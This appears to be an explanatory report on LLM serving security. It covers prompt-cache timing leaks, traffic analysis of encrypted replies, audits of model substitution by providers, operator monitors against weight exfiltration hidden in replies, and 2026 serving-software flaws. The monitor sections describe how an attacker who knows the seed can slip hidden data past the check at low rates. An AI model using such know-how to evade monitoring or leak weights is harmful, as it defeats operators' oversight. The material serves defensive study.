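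The researchers therefore compared two sets of 250 response times. In one set, the opening of each prompt matched a prompt that another account had just sent. In the other, every prompt was new. Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters, so a new prompt had almost no chance of matching anything in the cache. If the provider doesn't share its cache between the two accounts, every prompt is a cache miss and both sets of times follow the same distribution.

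The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks this. For every possible waiting time, it compares the share of responses in each set that arrived by then, and it takes the largest difference, D, in the direction of faster responses to the repeated openings. If both sets of n timings follow the same distribution, the probability of a difference of at least D is roughly

exp(−nD²).

Suppose 60% of responses to repeated openings arrive within 400 milliseconds, and 30% of responses to new prompts do. D is then at least 0.3, and the probability is at most exp(−22.5), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Gu and colleagues reported a cache only if this probability was below 10⁻⁸, which requires a D of about 0.27. They lowered the threshold further when they tried several versions of a test. Their results list fewer than 50 combinations of model and level of sharing, so the chance of any false alarm in the audit was below one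 in a million. They also randomized the order of the measurements so that gradual changes in load would affect both sets about equally.

Gu and colleagues found caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all users: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, not a chat model. The chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the eighth provider, shared caches only within an organization, as the companies' documentation stated.

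The strict threshold limits false alarms but makes the test more likely to miss a real cache. The test found no timing difference for DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's responses included the number of tokens read from the cache, showing that the prompts were hitting it. Some of the other eight providers with no detected cache may therefore have had one too.

Detecting that a provider shares its cache is also easier than telling from a single response whether the prompt was cached. For single responses, Gu and colleagues measured precision, the fraction of "cached" verdicts that are correct, and recall, the fraction of cached prompts that an attacker identifies. Precision averaged over all levels of recall was 0.70 to 0.90 at six of the seven providers and 1.00 at Replicate, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Detection became much harder for prompts well below 1,000 tokens, and the researchers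 couldn't recover unknown prompts token by token.

Gu and colleagues also concluded from the audit that OpenAI's embedding model reads text in one direction, like a chat model, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. The model reused the cache for prompts with the same opening and different endings, which is possible only if later tokens don't affect earlier ones. Giving each user a separate cache doesn't hide this design, because customers can run the test on their own prompts.

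The researchers informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache before the paper came out.

### Later tests

The figure of seven in 17 therefore describes 2024, and at least one of those results is out of date. In the audit, Fireworks shared its cache among all users. When Fahey tested it with a similar method in November and December 2025, accounts that called it directly no longer shared a cache. OpenAI and Groq also kept each account's cache separate in these tests. Fahey could not detect OpenAI's cache from timing, even within a single account, but could detect it from the cached-token counts in the responses.

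Cache sharing continued on OpenRouter, a commercial gateway that sends many customers' requests through its own provider accounts. In Fahey's tests, every response from Groq reported a cache hit on another OpenRouter customer's text, compared with 4.8% of responses from OpenAI. Sun and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026, covering 24 of the 28 eligible closed models among OpenRouter's most popular in the week to 1 August. They found sharing between accounts for 12 models and none for one, and the results for the other 11 were inconclusive. The 12 models handled about a third of the 28 models' traffic, but not all of that traffic was necessarily exposed, because OpenRouter can send requests for the same model along several routes.

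Through one commercial gateway, Sun and colleagues also used exact token counts to recover eight consecutive words that they had planted in a test account. Each word was one of four known options, and the experiment took 258 requests, including controls. They calculate that the same procedure would take 98,370 requests if each word could be any of 2,048. A provider can make this harder by rounding the reported counts. OpenAI rounds them down to a multiple of 128 for models before GPT-5.6, but not for newer ones.

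### What providers now promise

The documentation of three large providers now says who can share a cache:

| Service | Boundary that caches don't cross | Usual lifetime of cached text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Organization and processing region | At least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours for a higher price |
| Claude through Anthropic, Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry | Workspace | 5 minutes, or 1 hour for a higher price |
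| Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Organization | 5 minutes, or 1 hour for a higher price |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure, default setting | Azure subscription | 5 to 10 minutes after last use |

The entries come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and Microsoft's *Prompt caching*. The first two date from November 2026.

Which users share a model's cache can depend on where a customer buys access. Suppose a hospital's clinical and research departments both use Claude under one organization. If the hospital buys access directly from Anthropic, it can give each department its own workspace, so that neither can detect the other's cached text. Through Amazon Bedrock, the two departments would share a cache unless the hospital set up separate organizations.

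The longer a cache entry lasts, the more time people who share the cache have to test for someone else's text. OpenAI intends its 12-hour option for stable instructions and reference material, a sensible restriction for both privacy and cost. OpenAI also says it may keep entries longer than the chosen minimum.

Sun and colleagues tested cache isolation at three unnamed services. Two kept separate customers or workspaces apart. At the third, two teams that used the same conversation identifier appeared to share cached text. The researchers didn't repeat the test with different identifiers, so they can't say whether the identifier caused the sharing.

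### What encryption leaves visible

Separate caches protect a user from other customers but not from someone who can observe the user's network connection, because that eavesdropper measures the user's own reply as it arrives. Another customer can be anywhere but has to guess the user's text, and a cache hit shows only that someone sharing the cache sent that text. An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, a government or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, needs neither an account nor the exact text, and often knows whose connection it is.

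Web services encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS. The encryption makes the text unreadable but keeps its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + C,

where C is a small constant. If a service streams one token per message, a message containing "hypertension" is nine bytes longer than one containing "flu". The eavesdropper can't read either word but can record the size of every message and the time between messages. Other parts of the message, such as formatting, have a fairly constant length and hide little.

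In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used the sizes of encrypted messages to work out the length of each token, then had a language model guess sentences that fitted those lengths. They reconstructed about 27% of the text of replies. Cloudflare responded in March 2024 by adding random text to each message, but most providers did not follow until researchers had shown that sizes and timing also reveal a conversation's topic.

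### Whisper Leak: recognizing a topic

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could tell that someone was asking a chatbot about a sensitive topic. They chose the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognize the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, and tested them on 20 versions of the question kept out of training.

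Their main measure was precision averaged over all levels of recall, on which guessing would score about 50%. According to the paper's text, 17 models scored above 98%, but its results table lists only 12, plus one at exactly 98.0%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Message sizes usually revealed much more than timing. With Mistral Large, for example, the best classifier scored 100.0% using sizes alone and 64.3% using timing alone.

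In the test, almost half the conversations were about money laundering. For an eavesdropper watching ordinary traffic, the share would be tiny. McDonald and Bar Or therefore calculated what the precision would be with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. If r is the recall and f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, the projected precision is

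r / (r + 10,000 × f).

For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% at recall levels from 5% to 20%. For eight of them, it was still 100% at a recall of 50%, which means an eavesdropper could find half of the conversations about money laundering without flagging any others.

This projection is much less certain than it looks. A result of 100% means only that the classifier flagged none of the roughly 2,340 unrelated questions in the test set (a count inferred from the other reported figures). One false alarm would make f about 0.043%. In a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, the classifier would then find 50 of those but also flag about 427 unrelated ones, for a precision of 10.5%. Even with no false alarms in a test of this size, f could be as high as 0.13% (at 95% confidence), which would reduce the precision to about 4%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise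 reading the projection conservatively.

The experiment also favoured the attacker in other ways. It used one topic, and the researchers trained the classifiers on traffic from the same services and on similar versions of the question. The unrelated questions covered a wide range of subjects, so the experiment did little to test whether a classifier could distinguish money laundering from, say, tax evasion. Real conversations often have several turns and mix topics.

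However, more training data improved the classifiers, and a government could collect far more of it than two researchers did. An eavesdropper could also watch one person over many conversations and wait for a classifier to flag several of them. The study provides strong evidence that encrypted replies reveal something about their topic, but not that anyone could reliably pick out one conversation in 10,000.

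*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) describes a classifier that assigned encrypted conversations to one of six categories, such as programming or summarizing. Its average accuracy was 76.7%, compared with about 17% for guessing. It was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models had replied. The researchers ran the models on their own server, although the title refers to cloud services. Each category contained only ten prompts, so accuracy on new prompts may be lower.

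### Patterns from speculative decoding

With speculative decoding, the server may send all the tokens from one step in a single message. The sequence of message sizes in the traffic then shows which parts of the reply were easy to predict.

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested whether this sequence identifies the user's question. They imagined a medical chatbot that answers 50 known questions. The eavesdropper asks the chatbot each question up to 30 times, trains a classifier on the message sizes, and then tries to identify a patient's question from the encrypted reply.

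The researchers tested four drafting methods. REST looks up likely continuations in a store of existing text, BiLD uses a small draft model, LADE reuses word sequences from earlier output, and EAGLE drafts from the target model's internal state. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Random guessing would be correct 2% of the time.

| Drafting method | Known questions, temperature 0.3 | Known questions, temperature 1.0 | Reworded questions, best result |
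|---|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% | 40% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% | 20% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% | 18.8% |
| EAGLE, on a vLLM server | 77.6% | 24.0% | Not tested |

The last column is the most relevant to real users, who rarely phrase a question exactly as an attacker expects. In another test, the classifier was trained only on questions about 50 common diseases and then had to identify a disease with symptoms similar to those of the patient's disease. It succeeded in 23 to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing.

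The eavesdropper doesn't need to be near the server. In the EAGLE test, the client was more than 1,500 miles away. An attack that used only the time between messages reached at most 14.4% accuracy in that test, and 6.4% under simulated heavy load. The size-based attack was unaffected because load doesn't change message sizes. Hiding each token's length wasn't enough to prevent the leak, because the number of tokens per message still varied. Wei and colleagues ran these tests on their own servers, so the results show what speculative decoding can reveal but not how much any commercial service reveals.

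An ordinary customer, rather than an eavesdropper, could carry out one of their attacks. With REST, tokens that arrive together must come from the store of existing text, so a customer could work out what the store contained. In three hours, the researchers recovered about 200,000 different sequences from a store of 120,000 conversations. Separate KV caches wouldn't prevent this, because the store isn't part of the cache. Wei and colleagues recommend putting only public text in the store and removing personal details from it.

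### Patterns from the length of a reply

A service can avoid these patterns by sending each reply in one piece, but the total time still reveals roughly how many tokens the model wrote. At 50 tokens per second, a 60-token explanation takes 1.2 seconds and a 90-token one takes 1.8. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) showed in *Time Will Tell* that such differences in time can reveal the result of a task.

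Their first example was translation. Models split some languages into many more tokens than others, so they take longer to produce the same amount of text in those languages. An eavesdropper who observed the timing and encrypted size of 50 translations by one user could identify the target language with an average precision of 76 to 83%, depending on the model. Precision was 100% for Chinese and Russian on all three models, but only 34% for Portuguese on one of them.

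In the second example, a model sorted texts into two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and explained each decision. Explanations for one class tended to be longer. From the response time alone, the researchers identified the class correctly in 74.7% of cases on OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with about 50% for guessing. They tested the real commercial service over the internet, but played both the user and the eavesdropper. GPT-4o's speed varied so much that response time was only weakly correlated with length (0.37, compared with at least 0.987 on the researchers' own machine). They partly corrected for this by measuring the service's speed at about the same time.

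The attacker has to know the application's task and be able to use the application to collect examples. This is realistic for a public translation service, but much less so for a company's internal tool.

### Padding, grouping and extra packets

Providers can hide these patterns by adding filler to each packet (padding), sending several tokens together, or inserting fake packets. The table shows how well each method worked. The first three rows give Whisper Leak's average precision. The others give the share of the 50 known medical questions that the classifier identified, at a temperature of 0.8.

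| Countermeasure | Tested on | Attack's score without it | Attack's score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Groups of five tokens | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake packets | GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | REST | 100% | 27% | 5 to 8 times the text data |
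| Tokens from 20 steps grouped | REST | 100% | 52% | Long pauses between bursts |
| Tokens from 20 steps grouped | LADE | 65% | 9.2% | Long pauses between bursts |
| Padding to 1,024 bytes | REST, BiLD and LADE | 49–100% | 2%, the same as guessing | 230 times the text data |

McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini for the first three rows because it was unusually hard to protect. Grouping five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested. But in their main experiment, Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and the attack still scored 99% against them, so a provider needs to test grouping on its own service. They simulated grouping and fake packets on recorded traffic, while the padding result comes from live traffic.

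Random padding still leaks some information because it averages out over a long reply. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 48 random bytes to each of 200 messages. The expected total is 4,800 bytes, and the actual total will usually be within about 400 bytes of that. An eavesdropper can subtract 4,800 from the observed size to roughly estimate the length of the text. Padding also doesn't change the number of messages or the time between them.

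Padding every message to the same size avoids this, though it can't hide the total response time. It also increases message size by less than the reported factor of 230, because Wei and colleagues counted only the text of the tokens, which averages about 4.5 bytes per message. If each message also contained 200 bytes of formatting, padding the text to 1,024 bytes would make the message about six times as large.

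To hide that as well, a provider would have to delay short replies until they took as long as the longest expected one. For translation, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would make replies take 93% longer on average with one model and about 13% longer with two others. In their tests, asking the model for explanations of a fixed length reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9% but did not help with Gemma 2, a small open model.

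After McDonald and Bar Or contacted the providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced countermeasures in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to streamed messages, as Cloudflare does. As of November 2025, several other providers had declined to act or hadn't replied.

McDonald and Bar Or, who both work at Microsoft, judge that padding probably reduces the attack below the level of a practical risk. Their main results offer some support. In those tests, the same Azure model without padding scored 93.4%, with a projected precision of only 2.3% at a recall of 10%. That score is close to the 92.9% it got with padding in the later test. But the projection depends on a handful of false alarms, and the classifiers in the study improved with more data, so a user worried about surveillance can't rely on padding alone.

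## Tests of whether a response came from the stated model

A customer who pays for one model can't see whether a different one answered. A provider can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, or to a copy of the right model with its weights rounded to fewer bits. Some providers announce that they switch models for certain requests, but a customer can't rule out unannounced switches. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of services failed a test of the model's identity. One service sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

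Operators have a related problem, because an attacker who takes over a server can alter its replies without making them look unusual. The obvious test in both cases is to rerun the request on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers.

### Why running the request again doesn't work

Testing for identical replies fails even when random sampling is turned off, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to commercial services offering two open models and put the same questions to copies of the models on their own machines. The replies never matched exactly.

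The main reason is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost because it is too small to change 10²⁰. The differences inside a model are usually much smaller, but they can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times without random sampling and got 80 different replies. It showed that replies vary mainly because the batch size changes with other customers' traffic. A common explanation had been that the GPU's parallel threads can finish in any order, but multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives the same result every time. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server, and its answers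 to 33 of 1,319 maths problems changed.

A computation is batch-invariant if a request's output is bit-for-bit identical no matter which other requests share its batch. GPU programs, called kernels, often split a long sum into a number of groups that depends on the batch. A batch-invariant kernel always uses the same groups, even when a different split would be faster. When Thinking Machines used such kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

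Changing the kernels isn't always enough to make outputs repeatable. The engine may choose kernels based on batch size, and two kernels can round the same sum differently. The scheduler and the cache can also affect the result. Xin and colleagues explain that processing 150 tokens in one prefill groups the numbers differently from processing 100 in prefill and 50 in decode. *Vosti* (2026) therefore treats repeatability as a property of the whole serving system.

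Batch invariance has slowed inference. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's repeatable mode was mostly 25 to 45% slower than its normal one. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a new request joined ten ordinary ones already in progress. The server produced 931 tokens per second when the new request was also ordinary, but only about 415 when it required a repeatable answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels.

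In newer tests by Xin and colleagues, the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Detent keeps fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fixes the few batch-dependent values that determine which kernel runs. The operator has to tune these values to the traffic, because values tuned for a different kind of traffic can make serving take about four times as long.

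Batch invariance lets an operator repeat its own computations, but it helps outside customers much less. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each be perfectly repeatable and still give different results. A customer whose GPUs or software differ from the operator's therefore needs a statistical test.

### Tests by customers

A test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an honest service, and its power is the probability that it flags a dishonest one. The two figures have to be read together, because a test that never flags anything has no false alarms but also no power.

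Cai and colleagues found that most existing tests were poor at detecting small changes to a model. Text classifiers were only 49 to 52% accurate at telling a model from its eight-bit version, where guessing would give 50%. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family, and hidden instructions could change the answer. Benchmark scores barely differed, with Llama-3-70B scoring 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and its eight-bit version scoring 77.8%. A provider could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

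Model equality testing, which statistically compares two sets of replies, worked better on large models. But it did no better than chance when only 20% of the replies came from the eight-bit version. Comparing token probabilities is more sensitive, though many services don't reveal them.

Cai and colleagues consider the most robust solution to be special hardware that certifies which software and model it is running. With 64 simultaneous requests on one H100 GPU, this protection reduced throughput by 2.9% and increased the time to the first token by 16%. However, the provider has to install the hardware, and the customer has to trust its manufacturer.

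*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses ordinary user questions, which a provider can't easily recognize as an audit. For each question, the auditor gets one reply from the service and 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks all 101 by how unusual their words are for that model. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over 100 questions, about ten of its replies should land in the most unusual tenth. If 25 do, the service is probably running something else.

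The test's power, averaged over all rates of substitution from 0 to 100%, was 0.39 to 0.64 for four-bit versions of three small models, but only 0.05 to 0.13 for eight-bit versions. The intended false-alarm rate was 0.05, so the test hardly detected the eight-bit versions. It was much better at detecting hidden instructions that weakened a model's safeguards, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

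The same study shows how a trivial difference can mislead an auditor. Model equality testing flagged one commercial service for Mistral-7B in every trial, because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

### Allowing for honest differences

Providers of the same model also choose different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default instructions, usually without documenting them. An auditor therefore can't compare a service with a single correct version. A service counts as honest if any legitimate combination of settings could explain its replies. Allowing for all of these settings requires a higher threshold, which makes a test catch fewer substitutions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds for model equality testing and the rank-based test this way in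 *API-TAIL*. With 200 requests, both tests had zero power to detect a service that replaced 10% of its replies.

Their own test, API-TAIL, relies on the fact that honest settings tend to shift all of a service's replies together, while a substitute model adds individual replies that look odd. The auditor runs the stated model on each reply and calculates

z = (S − E)/σ,

where S is how surprising the reply's tokens are to the model in total, E is the total expected if the model had written the reply itself, and σ is the typical variation. The auditor then chooses one temperature for the whole set of replies so that the z scores average roughly zero. This removes most of the shared shift. Finally, the auditor counts the replies with z above 3.

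If the scores followed a bell curve, an honest set of 200 replies would contain about 0.3 such replies on average. Mei and colleagues had to tolerate five to eight of them to allow for 16 to 19 honest combinations of settings.

They collected 143,955 replies from services on OpenRouter and from possible substitute models. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.069 on 26 honest services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. The table shows the test's power with 200 requests when a substitute produced 10% of the replies. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and used fixed settings, while long ones had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

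| Stated model | Substitute | Power, short replies | Power, long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
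| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 cases. The three weak results all involved the previous release of the stated model. Doubling the number of requests raised the power in the two cases with short replies to 0.62 and 0.71. In long replies, however, the version from the developer's own platform remained almost undetectable, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

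The results also depend on which settings the test counts as honest. When the researchers left penalties for repeated words off that list, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of short-reply audits.

A flag does not prove fraud. API-TAIL usually flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions to every request. If only one service in 20 substituted models, a test with a power of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 would flag slightly more honest services than dishonest ones. Most of the honest services in the study had false-alarm rates much lower than 0.05.

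The researchers simulated the substitutions by mixing real replies from a substitute model with replies they generated from the stated model. An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes up to about eight minutes on one GPU, but it requires the stated model's weights, so customers can't use it to check closed models.

### Auditing gateways

IRIS, an audit that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, doesn't need the model's weights. The auditor asks a gateway for coin flips, random digits or short random strings. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. The auditor learns these biases beforehand from a trusted source of the stated model and from likely substitutes.

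IRIS can also estimate how much of the traffic goes to a known substitute. Suppose 2% of the real model's answers look untypical, compared with 50% of the substitute's. If 16.4% of the gateway's answers look untypical, the estimated share from the substitute is

(0.164 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02) = 0.30.

A small pilot determines how many requests the audit needs. In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.017. These figures cover only pairs of models whose answers differed enough for the method to work. For known substitutes, the estimated share of substitution was within 0.04 of the true share.

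IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in number formats and GPU software. But Mei and colleagues would count many such differences as honest, so a customer can't treat a flag from IRIS as evidence of a cheaper model. Requests for random digits also stand out from ordinary traffic, so a dishonest gateway might recognize them and send them to the real model.

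### Tests by operators

An attacker who controls a model server could hide stolen data, such as the model's weights, in replies that look ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that limits how much data can leave this way. The operator has the weights and can record the seed, the number from which the engine derives its random choices. The weights, seed and prompt together determine the correct token at each position, except where rounding could change the choice.

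The entry server logs every prompt, reply and seed. A separate verification server picks logged replies at random and runs the model over each prompt and reply in a single prefill, which gives the token probabilities at every position. It then samples a token at each position using the recorded seed and compares it with the token the customer received. Each comparison uses the logged text up to that point, so one mismatch doesn't cause others.

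Rounding can cause harmless mismatches, so the check estimates how likely rounding was to produce each token in the reply. It accepts a token as safe if rounding was likely to produce it. Otherwise, it labels the token suspicious if the model ranked it near the top, and dangerous if the model ranked it lower.

To stay unnoticed, an attacker can choose only tokens that the check accepts. If the check accepts n tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ n bits of hidden data. In the experiments, rounding led the check to accept more than one token at about 2% of positions. With two acceptable tokens at each of these, a 1,000-token reply could carry at most 20 bits, compared with 16,000 if the attacker could choose freely from 65,536 tokens. An attacker might find prompts that increase the share of such positions.

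Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the replies could otherwise carry. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the service sends about one terabyte of text a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 0.01 (1%) in its abstract but as 0.01% in its list of contributions. The check judges individual tokens, so if errors were independent, a rate of 0.01% would cause at least one false alarm in about 5% of 500-token replies, and a rate of 1% would do so in about 99%.

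Checking a reply takes less computation time than generating it, because prefill uses the GPU three to five times as efficiently as decode. The operator can also check only a sample. If it checks 1% of replies and an attacker uses 1,000 of them, the chance that it checks none of the attacker's replies is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Checking 1% of replies would add roughly 1% or less to the total computation, unless the original requests had reused long cached prompts that the verification server must process again.

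The operator has to trust the verification server, the log, the entry server that controls outgoing traffic and the secret process that selects replies, but not the model server. The bound also assumes that the attacker can't use side channels, so it doesn't cover data hidden in the timing of replies.

### Monitoring without a fixed end

Rinberg and colleagues left operators to decide how to combine results from many replies. This is hard for a monitor that runs for months, because repeating a test with a fixed error rate eventually produces a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 replies, the rule raised a false alarm in 98 to 100% of honest sequences. It also missed every attack by an attacker who didn't know the seed.

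The new monitor takes into account how close the model was to choosing a different token. Even without an attack, 41 to 87% of replies contained at least one mismatch, and most mismatches occurred when the two leading tokens were so nearly tied that a small rounding difference could change the choice. A mismatch is harder to explain by rounding when the gap between the two tokens is wide.

The monitor uses seven minimum gap sizes. For each one, the operator first measures how often honest replies contain a mismatch with at least that gap, and sets a cautious upper limit q on that rate. The evidence of an attack starts at 1. After each reply, the monitor multiplies it by

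1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is a weight based on earlier replies. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, a reply with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If 10% of honest replies contain such a mismatch, the average factor is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the evidence doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 200 to 1/200, or 0.5%. The monitor averages the evidence over the seven gap sizes and raises an alarm at 200. There is also a chance of up to 0.5% that the operator has set one of the limits too low. The total probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

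In tests on four open models, the monitor raised no false alarms. When attackers didn't know the seed, it detected them in every sequence of replies, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knows the seed can imitate honest mismatches more closely. The table shows how often the monitor caught such an attacker within 250 replies, and the amount of hidden data in bits per token.

| Model | Lowest rate tested | Middle rate | Highest rate |
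|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 bits | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 bits | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 bits | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, whose honest replies contained more mismatches with wide gaps. Four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a whole model would be very slow, but leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 30 replies of the average length in the test.

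The researchers drew all the test sequences for each setting from the same 250 replies, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be with 1,000 independent sequences. The 1% limit applies only while the prompts, model, hardware and software resemble those used to measure the honest rates. If an attacker controlled the server during that measurement, the monitor would treat the attack as normal.

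The experiments processed one request at a time, so they don't show how many more honest mismatches would occur when batch sizes vary. Batch-invariant serving could remove the mismatches caused by batching and leave an attacker less room to hide data, but neither study tested this.

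## Case reports: flaws, break-ins and accidents in serving software

The checks by Rinberg and colleagues and by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assume that an attacker already controls a model server. Public records show several ways for that to happen. A disclosed flaw shows only that an attack is possible, and attackers never use many such flaws. A report of exploitation shows that somebody carried out an attack. Accidents show that the serving layer can corrupt replies or mix up users' data without an attacker.

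### Flaws disclosed in 2026

Security researchers identify software flaws by their number in a public catalogue called CVE. Five entries from 2026 concern widely used serving software:

| Flaw | Component | Possible consequence | Versions affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778 | vLLM, image processing | An attacker runs code on the server | From 0.8.3, before 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM, model loading | Code in a model's files runs against the operator's setting | From 0.10.1, before 0.18.0 | 0.18.0 |
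| CVE-2026-54234 | vLLM, speculative decoding | The engine crashes for all clients | Not stated in Red Hat's advisory | Restrict network access |
| CVE-2026-105192 | LMCache, multiprocess mode | An attacker runs code on the cache server | 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 | 0.5.6 |
| CVE-2026-137567 | llama.cpp, remote-computation server | An attacker crashes the server or runs code on it | Builds b11450 to b12657 | b12658 |

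Operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory so that an attacker who finds a bug doesn't know where the data is. The image-processing flaw weakened this protection. According to the NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, a vLLM error message revealed one of these positions, which reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. Combined with another flaw, in a media library, this leak could let the attacker run code on the server.

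An attacker exploits the model-loading flaw by publishing a malicious model and waiting for an operator to load it. Some models come with their own Python code, and vLLM has a setting that stops this code from running. According to the NVD entry, two of vLLM's source files ignored the setting. The code therefore ran even when the operator had explicitly forbidden it, and a review of the configuration would not have revealed the problem.

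The speculative decoding flaw was in the step that accepts or rejects drafted tokens. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, certain combinations of requests made that step produce a token outside the model's vocabulary, which crashed the engine's worker process. All clients then lost service until the worker restarted.

LMCache keeps KV caches outside the engine so that several servers can share them. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), an attacker could run commands on the cache server by sending a single network message, without logging in. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October, when no fixed version existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) dates the notice of the fix to 16 October, so operators had to protect themselves by other means for about nine days.

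By default, LMCache accepted connections only from its own machine. But operators who copied the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for managing many servers, got a configuration that accepted connections from every network. The official container images also ran the program with full administrator rights. Version 0.5.6 changed the example, the images and the message format that caused the flaw.

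vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four more flaws published on the same day, mostly in management interfaces that required no login. Through one of them, an outsider could read credentials, delete cached data or change tenants' quotas so that other tenants' text dropped out of the cache.

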